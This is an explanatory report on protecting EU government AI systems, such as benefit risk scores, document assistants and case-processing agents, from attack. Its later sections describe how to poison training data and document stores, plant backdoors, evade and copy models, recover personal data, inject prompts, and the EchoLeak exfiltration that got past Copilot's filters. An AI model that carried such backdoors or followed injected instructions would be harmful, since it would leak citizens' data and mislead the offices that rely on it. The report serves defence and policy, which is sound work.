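# Protecting government AI systems from attack: the work of national cybersecurity bodies and the EU AI Act

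## What AI do governments run, and who is responsible for its security?

Public authorities in the European Union use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose which benefit claims to check, search internal rules, answer citizens and prepare decisions on applications. Protecting these systems is partly ordinary cybersecurity, because they depend on servers, networks and passwords like any other software. But an attacker can also manipulate an AI system through its training data or the text it is given, without breaking into a computer. The two most directly relevant EU laws are the AI Act, which sets security requirements for the AI systems it classes as high-risk, and the NIS2 Directive, which imposes general cybersecurity duties on critical sectors, including public administration.

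An AI model is the trained mathematical component that turns an input into a prediction, a score or a piece of text. An AI system is the model together with the data, software, interfaces and permissions around it. The system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something in, take something out or change something.

Figures on how much AI governments run are incomplete. *AI and the public administration* (2026), by the French government inspectorates IGAS, IGF and IGA, reports more than 140 AI products in the central state, with between 0 and 74 projects per ministry. It also reports that 73% of municipalities with fewer than 3,500 inhabitants have no AI projects. Official inventories also miss what staff use on their own initiative. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites a European Commission survey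 from early 2024 in which 30% of public managers already used ChatGPT or something similar at work. Civil servants often use these tools without formal approval, and their offices cannot protect systems they do not know about.

### Three typical uses

France's family benefits funds, the Caisses d'allocations familiales (Caf), pay 13.8 million households every month and check some of them for errors. Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains the new risk score that the funds have used since January 2026 to help choose whom to check. Inspectors had audited 12,000 files at random, and statisticians marked the 18% with an overpayment of at least €600 running for at least six months. The statisticians then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a household and converts the sum into a probability of such an overpayment.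 Having a partner without a job multiplies the odds by 1.3, while having a professional guardian manage the file multiplies them by 0.3.

Every month the software scores and ranks all claimants. Inspectors work from the ranking but can depart from it, for instance to plan a sensible round of home visits. The fund calls this data mining and mentions AI techniques only for later projects, but the software is still a model in the sense used here because its weights come from data. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the campaign group La Quadrature du Net describes the case it has pursued against the software since October 2024, over surveillance and discrimination, before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

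Austria's federal government uses an AI assistant called KI-SUN to answer staff questions about the roughly 60 applications in its personnel administration. The federal computing centre BRZ, which operates KI-SUN, built it with the Federal Chancellery for more than 120,000 users. The instructions for the applications fill some 170 documents and more than 7,000 pages. KI-SUN uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches these documents for passages that match the question, then gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. According to *SAP-Personalmanagement mit KI inside* (2026), a promotional account by BRZ, staff can switch between language models at any time, and functions that carry out tasks for the user are already in trials.

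An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools, such as sending mail or changing records. Germany tested agents in 20 pilot projects across 19 municipalities between March and May 2026, and 80% of the projects used real municipal data. In the district of Borken, software from the company deepset handled applications for help with the cost of care. It split each bundle of papers into separate documents, named and sorted them, and extracted financial data for the check on the applicant's assets. *Deutschland kann KI*, from the digital ministry (BMDS), puts the product in its most autonomous class, systems that use tools on their own to read and write data. Caseworkers made the final decision in every pilot. Their review was necessary in Borken because accuracy was 76.7% for sorting the documents and 60% for the asset check, against a target of more than 90%. Total processing time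 still fell by 20%.

### What an attack could damage

Security specialists distinguish between confidentiality (nobody reads data without permission), integrity (nobody alters the data or the system's behaviour without permission) and availability (the service works when people need it). How much each matters depends on the system.

The French funds hold details of income, family and housing for millions of people, so a leak would be serious. An attacker who altered a few weights would do less visible damage, sending inspectors to the wrong households month after month. An outage would matter less, because inspectors would lose their ranked list but the funds would still have their random audits and automatic comparisons with other agencies' records. In 2024 the previous version of the score prompted 166,000 of 31.5 million checks, under 1%, though these included 46% of all on-site inspections.

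The main worry with KI-SUN is integrity. Its documents are handbooks and internal rules, so if it were unavailable for a day, staff would go back to the originals. But a false passage about pay or leave could reach any of 120,000 people, in the confident prose of an official assistant. In Borken, confidentiality, integrity and availability all matter. The files contain bank records and evidence of illness, someone could lose their support if the caseworker missed a wrong asset figure, and a stoppage would lengthen the wait for people who already need care.

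### One system, layer by layer

Such a system can be divided in several ways. *Nachnutzung generativer KI-Systeme* (Tiemann and Wachsmann, 2026) compares seven language-model systems in German public administration and divides them into a user interface, a layer of services (document search, tools, agents) and a layer that runs the models. The draft guidelines from Italy's digital agency, AgID (*Bozza di Linee Guida per lo sviluppo di sistemi di Intelligenza Artificiale*), separate models, data sources, tools and the orchestrator that coordinates them. For security, it helps to add where the model came from, who hosts it and who supplies it. The table applies this finer division to a document assistant like KI-SUN, including the task functions that BRZ plans. Its entries are possibilities that follow from the design and do not describe any known incident in Austria.

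| Layer | What an attacker could read | What an attacker could change | What an attacker could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Personal or confidential records among the examples | What the model learns, before the office ever receives it | Retraining, if the data disappear |
| Model | Its parameters, or enough answers to build an imitation | The parameters, and with them every later answer | Every function that relies on the model |
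| Document store | Handbooks, internal rules, files that staff upload | Passages that the assistant will repeat as fact | Search across the documents |
| Prompts | The office's hidden instructions and users' questions | The task and limits that the model works under | Normal service, by flooding it with requests |
| Tools and permissions | Any record that the system's account can open | Any record or message that the account can write | Workflows that depend on those records |
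| Hosting | Stored files, logs and traffic | Software and settings | The whole service |
| Supplier | Data that pass through the supplier's hands | Model versions, components and default settings | Access to the model, for many customers at once |

The layers differ considerably between governments. By the time a ministry connects a language model, the developer has usually trained it on text the ministry cannot inspect. The French fund has more control over its training data, because it drew the sample from its own random audits, and the national audit court examines how representative that sample is. To skew the score through its training data, someone would have to corrupt the audits themselves. The fund also does not rely on keeping the model secret. Caf put the source code online for the first time in early 2026, and its technical note lists the weights. Dishonest claimants can now see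 which facts raise a score. This is a disadvantage for the fund, but its random audits and data comparisons do not depend on the score, and the public can examine the model.

A document store is more exposed to attack when more people can add to it. KI-SUN draws on a defined body of official material. BärGPT, an open-source assistant that Berlin rolled out to its civil servants in November 2025, comes with a set of standard documents and also keeps the files that users upload, according to *BärGPT*, a case description from the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA). An agent that processes applications is even more exposed, because anyone entitled to apply can submit text for it to read.

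Where government AI is hosted attracts most of the political attention. LLMoin, a text assistant with more than 80,000 users in five German states, runs on OpenAI models on European servers of Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to *KI-Agenten in der Verwaltung*, a presentation from Brandenburg's academy for public administration (LAköV). Staff at Bulgaria's tax authority instead search tax and social security law with a Bulgarian language model on the authority's own hardware, which is meant to prevent leaks, Digital Watch reports in *Bulgaria becomes first country to deploy a national AI model*.

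Owning the hardware removes the outside host but does not protect the document store or the tools. Panellists at a Slovak discussion summarised by ITAPA warned of false security, because an office that runs a model on its own premises but lets it browse the web and open internal files is just as exposed. The model's permissions probably deserve more scrutiny than the server's location.

Suppliers are the hardest layer for an office to see. BMDS judged that two of the nine start-ups in the German pilots had built products that depended heavily on particular providers, four had independent architectures, and three fell in between. AI can also be part of products that an institution already owns. The Next Web (2026) reported that in February 2026 the European Parliament rolled back the built-in AI features on the tablets and smartphones it issues, and advised members to check the AI settings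 on their private devices too.

### What differs from ordinary software

A programmer writes each rule of a benefits calculator into its code, which a reviewer can compare with the law. The French fund's rule that a guardian lowers the risk of error came instead from a regression on audited files. With at most 17 variables, an expert can still read every weight and ask whether it makes sense. A large language model has billions of parameters and no list of rules, so reading it line by line will not show whether someone has tampered with it. Offices have to rely on testing instead, and the results are percentages. This helps an attacker, because a little deliberate corruption could pass for ordinary error in a system that already gets four in ten asset checks wrong, as in Borken.

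Language models also mix instructions with data. A model receives the office's instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's question as one stream of text, whereas a well-built database treats whatever a citizen types into the surname field as a surname. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, in its *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), calls it a fundamental vulnerability that models "cannot reliably distinguish between legitimate instructions and malicious content" in the data they process. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, text that makes a model follow their instructions. The weakness is inherent in the design of both KI-SUN and the Borken agent. The French score does not have it, because a regression accepts only numbers and categories, so text in a claim form cannot give it instructions.

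Updates can also change how a system behaves, even when no attacker is involved. NCSC cites Tessa, a chatbot of the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States. The association suspended it in 2023 after a move to a generative AI system led to harmful dieting advice, which NCSC attributes to too little testing after the change. The French fund avoids this risk by freezing its model for several years. It does so mainly to prevent feedback loops, in which a model learns from the checks it has itself prompted, but the freeze also means that earlier test results still apply. KI-SUN's exchangeable models let BRZ drop a supplier that fails or suffers a breach, but each switch makes earlier test results less reliable.

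These risks add to the older ones. NCSC points out that AI projects move more data between systems and often need wide access and a growing number of passwords and keys, which attackers can steal. Unpatched servers also remain a risk. The German pilot team concluded that conventional IT security checks are not enough for agents, and ran separate workshops on threats specific to AI.

### Who is responsible

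The AI Act divides responsibility between two main roles. A provider develops or commissions an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, as public bodies usually do. One organisation can be both, for example when an authority builds a tool for its own staff. In the German pilots, each municipality was the deployer (*Betreiberin*) and had formal final responsibility for the use of data.

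A deployer can be responsible for the security of parts of an AI system that it does not control. The municipality of Grünheide in Brandenburg, which has used LLMoin since March 2026, can decide which employees log in and what they upload, but it does not control OpenAI's models or Microsoft's servers.

Four kinds of public body stand around the providers and deployers:

- A national cybersecurity body, such as Italy's ACN or Ireland's NCSC, warns of cyber threats, coordinates the defence against them and helps with the response.
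- A CSIRT, or computer security incident response team, receives incident reports and helps victims. It often sits inside the national cybersecurity body.
- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes guidance and supports the member states.
- A market surveillance authority checks compliance with the AI Act and enforces it.

Deployers and the companies that host their systems are therefore responsible for day-to-day operation. ENISA and the national cybersecurity bodies advise, CSIRTs assist, and market surveillance authorities can compel compliance. These roles can overlap, because a government may also give its cybersecurity body enforcement powers under NIS2 or the AI Act.

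Ireland's NCSC is at an early stage in its advisory role. Its web page *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* offers public bodies NCSC's risk assessment and a set of guidelines, and lists two further aids as "coming soon": a mapping to the security framework that Irish bodies already use, and a workbook in which project teams can record risks and who owns them. Before writing the assessment, NCSC sent a survey to 77 people in the public sector. Only twelve replied, too few to represent the Irish state, but the interviews that followed gave similar results. Most of the organisations had an AI policy and some basic controls, but few had any monitoring designed for AI.

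## How can an attacker corrupt, fool or copy a government model?

There are four main types of attack on AI models. Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from or looks up, to make it behave as the attacker wants. Model poisoning means tampering with the trained model's parameters, or with a pre-trained component used in the system. Evasion means crafting an input that the unaltered model gets wrong. Confidentiality attacks extract parameters, hidden instructions or facts about the people in the training data. A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists countermeasures for all four.

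### Poisoning the data

Poisoning a small statistical model means changing the proportions in its training data. The French family benefits funds, for example, audited 12,000 files and fitted a risk score to the results. If 1,000 of those files showed income from abroad and inspectors found a serious overpayment in 250 of them, the odds for this group would be 250 to 750, or 0.33. A corrupt insider who marked 50 of the 250 as correct would lower the odds to 200 to 800, or 0.25. A score fitted to the altered files would understate the group's odds by about a quarter, although the insider changed only 0.4% of the sample.

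The office would then send too few inspectors to that group. Falsifying audits in the other direction would lead it to send too many to honest households. NCSC describes a similar hypothetical case in which a disgruntled employee at an electricity grid operator alters past consumption figures, and the resulting forecasts direct power to the wrong areas. Outsiders can also corrupt the training data when a model retrains regularly on whatever the public submits.

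A second inspector can repeat some of the audits. Repeating 5% of them, or 600, gives a 92% chance of rechecking at least one of the 50 falsified ones. The check fails if the second inspector is also corrupt.

Large language models learn from far more text than anyone could audit, most of it from the public web. The main worry is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary testing misses it because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Researchers used to assume that to plant one, an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be an unrealistic amount for a large model.

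In October 2025 the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a test of that assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger word and several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

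The experimenters measured gibberish by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. Training on 100 poisoned documents failed to create the backdoor, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

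Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000.

The pretraining result has limits. Producing gibberish after a trigger word is a simple behaviour that does little damage beyond a loss of service, and 13 billion parameters is modest for a language model. The models also did not go through post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. Anthropic also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into a developer's training set, rather than the number of documents needed.

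The difficulty of poisoning a model's training data depends on the route. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who posts in the comment sections of websites. Of 181,857 pages from a large public web archive, 3.4% had comments. About 72% of the planted comments survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplied together, these rates give an attempt on a random page a 0.13% chance of success. An attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting. Advertisements failed as a route because their text never reached the extracted pages.

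It is less clear whether the poison still matters in a finished assistant, and two experiments from 2026 found opposite effects of model size. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, then gave the models ordinary instruction training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a command instead and found that the backdoor was stronger in larger models. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with 0.1% of the text poisoned, then used entirely clean data to turn them into agents. On 92.7% of test requests, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

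The trigger in that test was a folder path containing a company's name. A ministry's name could presumably work too, and the attacker would not have to plant anything on the ministry's computers. A rare string of symbols worked much less well, at 10.5%. When the experimenters cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string triggered the harmful action on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run, although 250 documents had been plenty to trigger gibberish in the other experiment. Neither experiment tested models as large as those governments rent, so it remains open which of the two trends holds at that size.

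Developers can filter their training text, but an attack needs so few poisoned documents that a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting the text before training instead. Graf and colleagues tested a rewriting step and found that it removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of planted factual claims, which read like ordinary prose. A public body that buys the finished model cannot filter or rewrite the training text, but it can limit what an agent may do and require approval for risky actions. These controls work whatever the trigger is, though the approvals slow work down and take staff time.

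Poisoning a document store takes much less effort. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on rented language models, describes an experiment called PoisonedRAG. Researchers added five texts per target question to a store of millions of documents, and the assistant gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. The planted texts closely resemble the question, so the search ranks them first and the model uses them as evidence.

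An attacker who guessed a common question about appeal deadlines could make a citizens' assistant give the wrong date by planting a document that answers it. The attacker needs only permission to add documents, or a way to get a file into a folder that the software indexes. An office can restrict who adds material, record where each passage came from and show the source beside every answer. Updates then take longer because an editor has to approve them. A planted document can also contain instructions to the model, an attack called prompt injection that requires different defences.

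### Tampering with the finished model

Model poisoning requires access to the model's parameters. The attacker either gains write access to where an authority stores them or alters a model that the authority then downloads. For a risk score, the change might be a single number in a small file. For a language model, the attacker would normally fine-tune it on a few chosen examples and pass the result off as the original.

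Zhou and colleagues report that one research team removed the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20 by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the company's own service. The same team found that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the model's safety behaviour. A public body that fine-tunes a model on its own files should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards, even if it does not suspect an attack.

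In a hypothetical case from NCSC's assessment, state-sponsored attackers enter the environment where a public body is developing a diagnostic tool and alter the model, which then gives wrong diagnoses and leaks patient data. NCSC also warns that when a system combines updates from many devices into one shared model, a few compromised devices could corrupt it for everyone.

Sometimes an attacker hides conventional malware in a model's file instead of tampering with its parameters. Zhou and colleagues report that a scan of Hugging Face, a large public repository of models, found 91 models and nine dataset scripts that ran malicious code as soon as someone loaded them. File formats that store only numbers prevent most of these attacks and require little work beyond converting older models.

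An authority can protect a model's parameters by restricting who may write to them and by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the parameter file with the one its publisher released. The comparison takes minutes at most. A match proves that nobody has altered the file since publication, but not that the published version was free of corruption.

Inspecting the model directly is much harder. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the defender full access to the weights and told it what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The most successful method tried about 24,000 candidate triggers and recorded how often each one set off the behaviour. It identified the real trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the experimenters had put the real trigger on the list, and an inspector would not have that help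 if the trigger were an unknown phrase or a style of writing.

The search also takes a lot of computation. Examining one model for one kind of misbehaviour requires some 3.6 million answers, with about 150 test prompts per candidate. Three more sophisticated methods, which used the model's internal gradients to construct a trigger, never found the real one. They produced strings that made the model break its safety rules in some other way. Hughes and colleagues noticed that it was often easy to get poisoned models to break their safety rules in general, which may be a useful warning sign even when the trigger can't be found.

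### Fooling a trained model

Evasion starts from an honest input x with the correct answer y. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes the model f as wrong as possible, while keeping the altered input close to the original:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The limit ε is the most that any one feature may change. In a photograph the features are the pixels, and a small ε means a person would see no difference.

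A linear fraud score, which is a weighted sum of features, shows why small changes can be enough to fool a model. Suppose the score has 100 features on comparable scales, each weight is 0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker can change each feature by at most ε = 0.1. The attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every feature with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change reduces the score by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, but all 100 together reduce it by 0.5.

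If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in the French logistic regression, a fall of 0.5 turns a 50% probability of error into 38%. That could take a claim out of the group that inspectors visit. The largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, so an attacker can shift the score further in a model with many features. With at most 17 features, as in the French score, and weights of the same size, the shift could not exceed 0.085.

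In the French score, facts such as having a professional guardian are either true or false, so nobody can adjust them slightly. A claimant who falsely declared a guardian would multiply the odds by 0.3, which lowers a probability of 50% to 23%. This is a bigger shift than in the 100-feature example, but the fund can check the declaration.

To know which way to push each feature, an attacker needs the model's weights or a reasonable imitation of the model, so keeping the weights secret is only a partial defence. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) cites experiments in which inputs that fooled an imitation usually fooled the original too, even though the two models agreed only about 80% of the time. The same transfer occurs with text. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack that used openly available language models to find a nonsensical string, then added it to requests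 to closed models. In the original tests, it overcame the safety rules of GPT-3.5 in 86.6% of attempts and those of GPT-4 in 46.9%.

Developers can use adversarial training, in which they generate manipulated inputs during training and teach the model the correct answers to them. Every training step then includes a search for a harmful change to the input, which multiplies the computation required, and the model usually loses some accuracy on unmanipulated inputs. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kinds of change that the developers anticipated.

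A benefits office would probably gain more from checking the facts. An employer's payroll report is harder to manipulate than a figure the claimant types in. Random audits help too, because they don't depend on the score. Both take staff time, and random audits find fewer errors per visit than targeted ones.

### Copying a model

In model extraction, an attacker sends inputs to a model and uses the outputs to build a copy. For a logistic regression, this takes only school algebra. When the model returns a probability p, the attacker can calculate log(p / (1 − p)) to recover the weighted sum of the inputs. Each output then gives one linear equation in the unknown weights.

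A score with 20 features has 20 weights and one constant, so 21 equations are enough. The attacker can first submit a case in which every feature is zero. If the answer is 20%, the constant is its log-odds, −1.39. The attacker then sets only the first feature to one. If the answer rises to 25%, the log-odds are −1.10 and the first weight is 0.29. Nineteen more queries reveal the other weights. If the service rejects such artificial cases, any 21 inputs will do, as long as none merely repeats information from the others.

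*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* describes copying models with two possible outcomes by sending them queries. The copies matched the originals on every test case after 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Decision trees took more queries, and one with 318 end points, built on US tax data, took 29,609.

Rounding the output gives limited protection. In tests on models with several possible outcomes, rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did much better than an attack without any probabilities. In the example above, rounding to whole percentages would leave an error of up to about 0.06 in the attacker's estimate of the first weight, which more queries with varied inputs would reduce.

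Returning only a decision, such as "inspect" or "do not inspect", makes a bigger difference. The attacker then has to search for the boundary between the two, which took about 50 times as many queries in the 2016 study. That suggests roughly 1,000 queries for 21 unknowns. Under a limit of ten queries a day, a single user could copy the model in three days if it returned exact probabilities, but would need more than three months if it returned only decisions.

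Query limits only work if the service can recognise each user. In *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), spreading the queries over 400 accounts defeated a detector that monitored each account separately. Governments have an advantage because they can require a verified electronic identity for each account, though not for an anonymous benefits calculator.

A copied fraud score would let dishonest claimants test answers in private until they found ones that the original would not flag. The French funds publish their formula, so they lose nothing if someone copies it. An authority that wants secrecy should not show applicants their scores at all, but then honest applicants cannot point out errors in them.

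Copying a language model means training a smaller one on its answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of doing this and ten defences, mostly with 1,000 questions per attack. Each defence worked against some attacks and failed against others. Two detectors recognised questions that the attack software had generated from templates, but when questions came from an ordinary pool, the detectors could hardly distinguish them from normal use. Some defences alter the answers so that the smaller model learns less from them. One of these hindered the template-based attack but had little effect on two of the others.

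When an authority rents the model, such a copy mainly harms the developer. The authority's own instructions to the model are easier to steal. Zhou and colleagues report that simple text queries reliably extracted hidden instructions, including from commercial products, and that telling the model to keep them secret is a weak defence. Public bodies should assume that outsiders will read these instructions, and keep passwords and internal thresholds out of them.

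### Recovering facts about people

In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's output to work out the personal data behind it. Someone who knows a household's exact risk score, the formula and all but one of the household's details can try each possible value of the missing detail and see which one reproduces the score. The attacker might be a curious employee or someone with a leaked list of scores. Such a leak could therefore expose personal details that were not on the list.

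Some models make this even easier because they store part of their training data. In the 2016 study, queries to one such type, a kernel logistic regression, recovered images of handwritten digits from the training set. Language models can also memorise text word for word, especially if they are large and the text appears many times. According to Zhou and colleagues, one attack caused ChatGPT to reproduce training data at about 150 times the normal rate, and other attacks recovered personal details from fine-tuned models. A model that an authority fine-tuned on case files could repeat a claimant's name and diagnosis to another user.

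Membership inference asks something narrower, whether a particular person's record was in the training data at all. That can be sensitive in itself if the data came from psychiatric patients or people under criminal investigation. Models tend to fit the examples they were trained on slightly better than similar new ones. The attacker measures how well the model fits the record and compares two likelihoods:

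likelihood of this fit if the record was in the training data ÷ likelihood of this fit if it was not

An attacker can try to find out whether a person's record was in a model's training data. The attacker trains imitation models, some with the record and some without it, and observes how well each group fits the record. The attacker uses the results to estimate how likely the target model's output would be if it had been trained with the record, and how likely if it had not. A high ratio of the first likelihood to the second suggests that the person was in the data. The attacker needs the target model's probabilities, some similar data and enough computing power to train the imitations.

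Average accuracy is a misleading measure of such an attack. The French sample contained 12,000 of 13.8 million households. An attack that recognised all 12,000 but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would have an average accuracy of 99.5% over the two groups. Yet it would produce 138,000 false alarms, and 92% of the households on its list would never have been in the sample. An attack that found only 5% of the sample but wrongly flagged just one outsider in 100,000 would have an average accuracy of 52.5%, barely better than chance. But its list would contain about 600 correct households and 138 wrong ones, so anyone on it would have good reason to worry. Security testers should therefore report how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate.

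The risk is small for the French score because a formula with so few weights hardly depends on any one of 12,000 files, and being in a random audit is not very sensitive information. Zhou and colleagues also report that a large evaluation of language models found membership inference on pretraining data barely better than guessing. Many earlier successes had come from differences between the test texts that were in the training data and those that were not, which an attacker could spot without learning anything about membership. Fine-tuning data is at greater risk because there is less of it and it is more repetitive.

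Differential privacy offers the firmest mathematical guarantee of any defence. The developer adds calibrated random noise during training. In the basic version, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most eᵏ, where the developer chooses k. This limits how accurate membership inference can be. If k is 1, the factor is about 2.7, so an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of people outside the training data can correctly flag at most 0.27% of people in it.

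The noise makes the model less accurate. Accuracy usually drops most for small datasets and for small groups within them, because fewer records average out the noise. For a benefits authority, this means more mistakes about unusual households, which may already be the hardest to assess. The NCSC recommends differential privacy together with less detailed outputs, query limits and logs of unusual queries.

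Differential privacy does not prevent copying. The 2016 study gives an example: a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero is perfectly private, but anyone can recover the zeros with a few queries. The privacy guarantee also does not cover the software around the model. Zhou and colleagues describe how output filters and the removal of duplicates from training data can reveal what the data contained. Removing names and case numbers before training is cheaper than differential privacy, but the remaining details may still identify someone.

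### Renting a model or training one

The table compares an authority that rents a language model with one that trains its own risk score.

| Attack | Rented language model | Self-trained risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Possible through the developer's web sources, but hard to aim at one customer | Realistic for an insider, or for outsiders if the model retrains on their submissions |
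| Poisoned document store | Realistic if many people can add documents | Not applicable |
| Altered parameters | Requires a breach at the provider | Requires write access to the authority's files |
| Evasion | Realistic for anyone who can submit text | Realistic for claimants who know or can imitate the weights |
| Copying | Mostly the developer's loss, apart from the office's instructions | Easy if users see exact scores |
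| Recovering training data | Mostly the developer's problem, unless the office fine-tunes the model | Depends on the type of model and the detail of its outputs |

Renting a model also brings risks that an authority with its own model avoids. Providers often store the beginnings of recent prompts to save computing time, so a prompt with the same opening gets a faster answer. If customers share this store, one customer can guess another's prompt and confirm the guess by timing the reply. Zhou and colleagues report that researchers who examined 17 commercial providers in late 2024 detected stored prompts at eight, seven of which shared them between users. A contract can require separate storage for each customer, but the service will then be slower or more expensive.

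A customer cannot easily tell which model it is getting, either. Another team cited by Zhou and colleagues compared 31 hosted versions of Meta's open Llama models with the originals in mid-2024, and 11 gave measurably different outputs. The provider may only have compressed the model to save money, but the authority's earlier safety tests would no longer apply. Customers can make this comparison themselves only if the developer has published the model's parameters. With a closed model, they can only check whether its answers have changed since the last test.

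Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues examined, customers could use 20 without the provider's help. None of these 20 was a cryptographic or hardware method for protecting a customer's data from the provider. An authority that rents a model therefore has to get much of its protection through procurement. One that trains its own scoring model can repeat audits, freeze the model and control who sees the outputs, but it has to find the staff to do so.

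An authority that fine-tunes a rented model on case files still cannot inspect the original training data, and it adds a small dataset that a few hundred bad examples could corrupt. Its claimants' records also become the training data most at risk of disclosure. It would usually be safer to keep the files in a document store with strict access controls, where staff can correct or delete a record without retraining the model.

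## How can an assistant or agent be turned against the office that uses it?

Prompt injection can be direct, where the attacker types instructions into the system, or indirect, where the attacker puts them in a letter, file or web page that the model later reads while working for someone else.

Direct injection mainly threatens whatever the chat window can reach. NCSC describes how a Stanford University student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. A citizen could do the same to a municipal chatbot, or get it to offer a benefit that does not exist. The damage is greater if the assistant has more access than the user. For example, an employee who may open only her own personnel file could try to get her colleagues' files through an assistant that can open everyone's.

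Indirect injection is more dangerous for a public office, because it has to read documents that strangers send it all day. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant can hide an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, and the model may follow it. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system.

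### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a tax website inserts whatever a visitor types in the surname field directly into an SQL command. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, the database may return every taxpayer's record, because it can't distinguish the programmer's command from the visitor's text.

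Developers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot for the surname, and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as text to search for, never as part of the command. David C notes that SQL injection is now rare on websites.

A language model has no separate slot for data, because it predicts each token from a single stream of instructions and documents. Developers can put markers around a citizen's letter and train the model to give priority to the office's instructions. But the markers are tokens in the same stream, and the training only makes the model more likely to follow the office's instructions. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection.

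Separating information from instructions is harder still in office correspondence, because it is full of legitimate requests. "Please send future notices to my new address" is both information about a citizen and an instruction the office should carry out. A filter that removed every instruction would also remove these legitimate requests. The office has to establish what each sender is entitled to request, which depends more on permissions than on wording.

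David C therefore prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with extensive permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that some injections will succeed and limit what an attacker can then do.

### EchoLeak

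In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's mail and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee asks Copilot a question and its search retrieves the email along with internal documents, Copilot puts confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically contacts that address to load an image. The employee doesn't click anything and sees at most a broken image.

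Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove links from answers and a browser rule restricting where images could come from. Aim Labs got past all three. The link filter and the browser rule are conventional web security, and either could have stopped the automatic leak even after the model had followed the attacker's instructions.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately. Microsoft finished the patch in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft applied the patch on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything.

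Microsoft rated the severity of the EchoLeak flaw at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores measure how much harm an attack could do, but Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a commercial product. It proves that such a theft was possible, but it should not be counted as a recorded attack.

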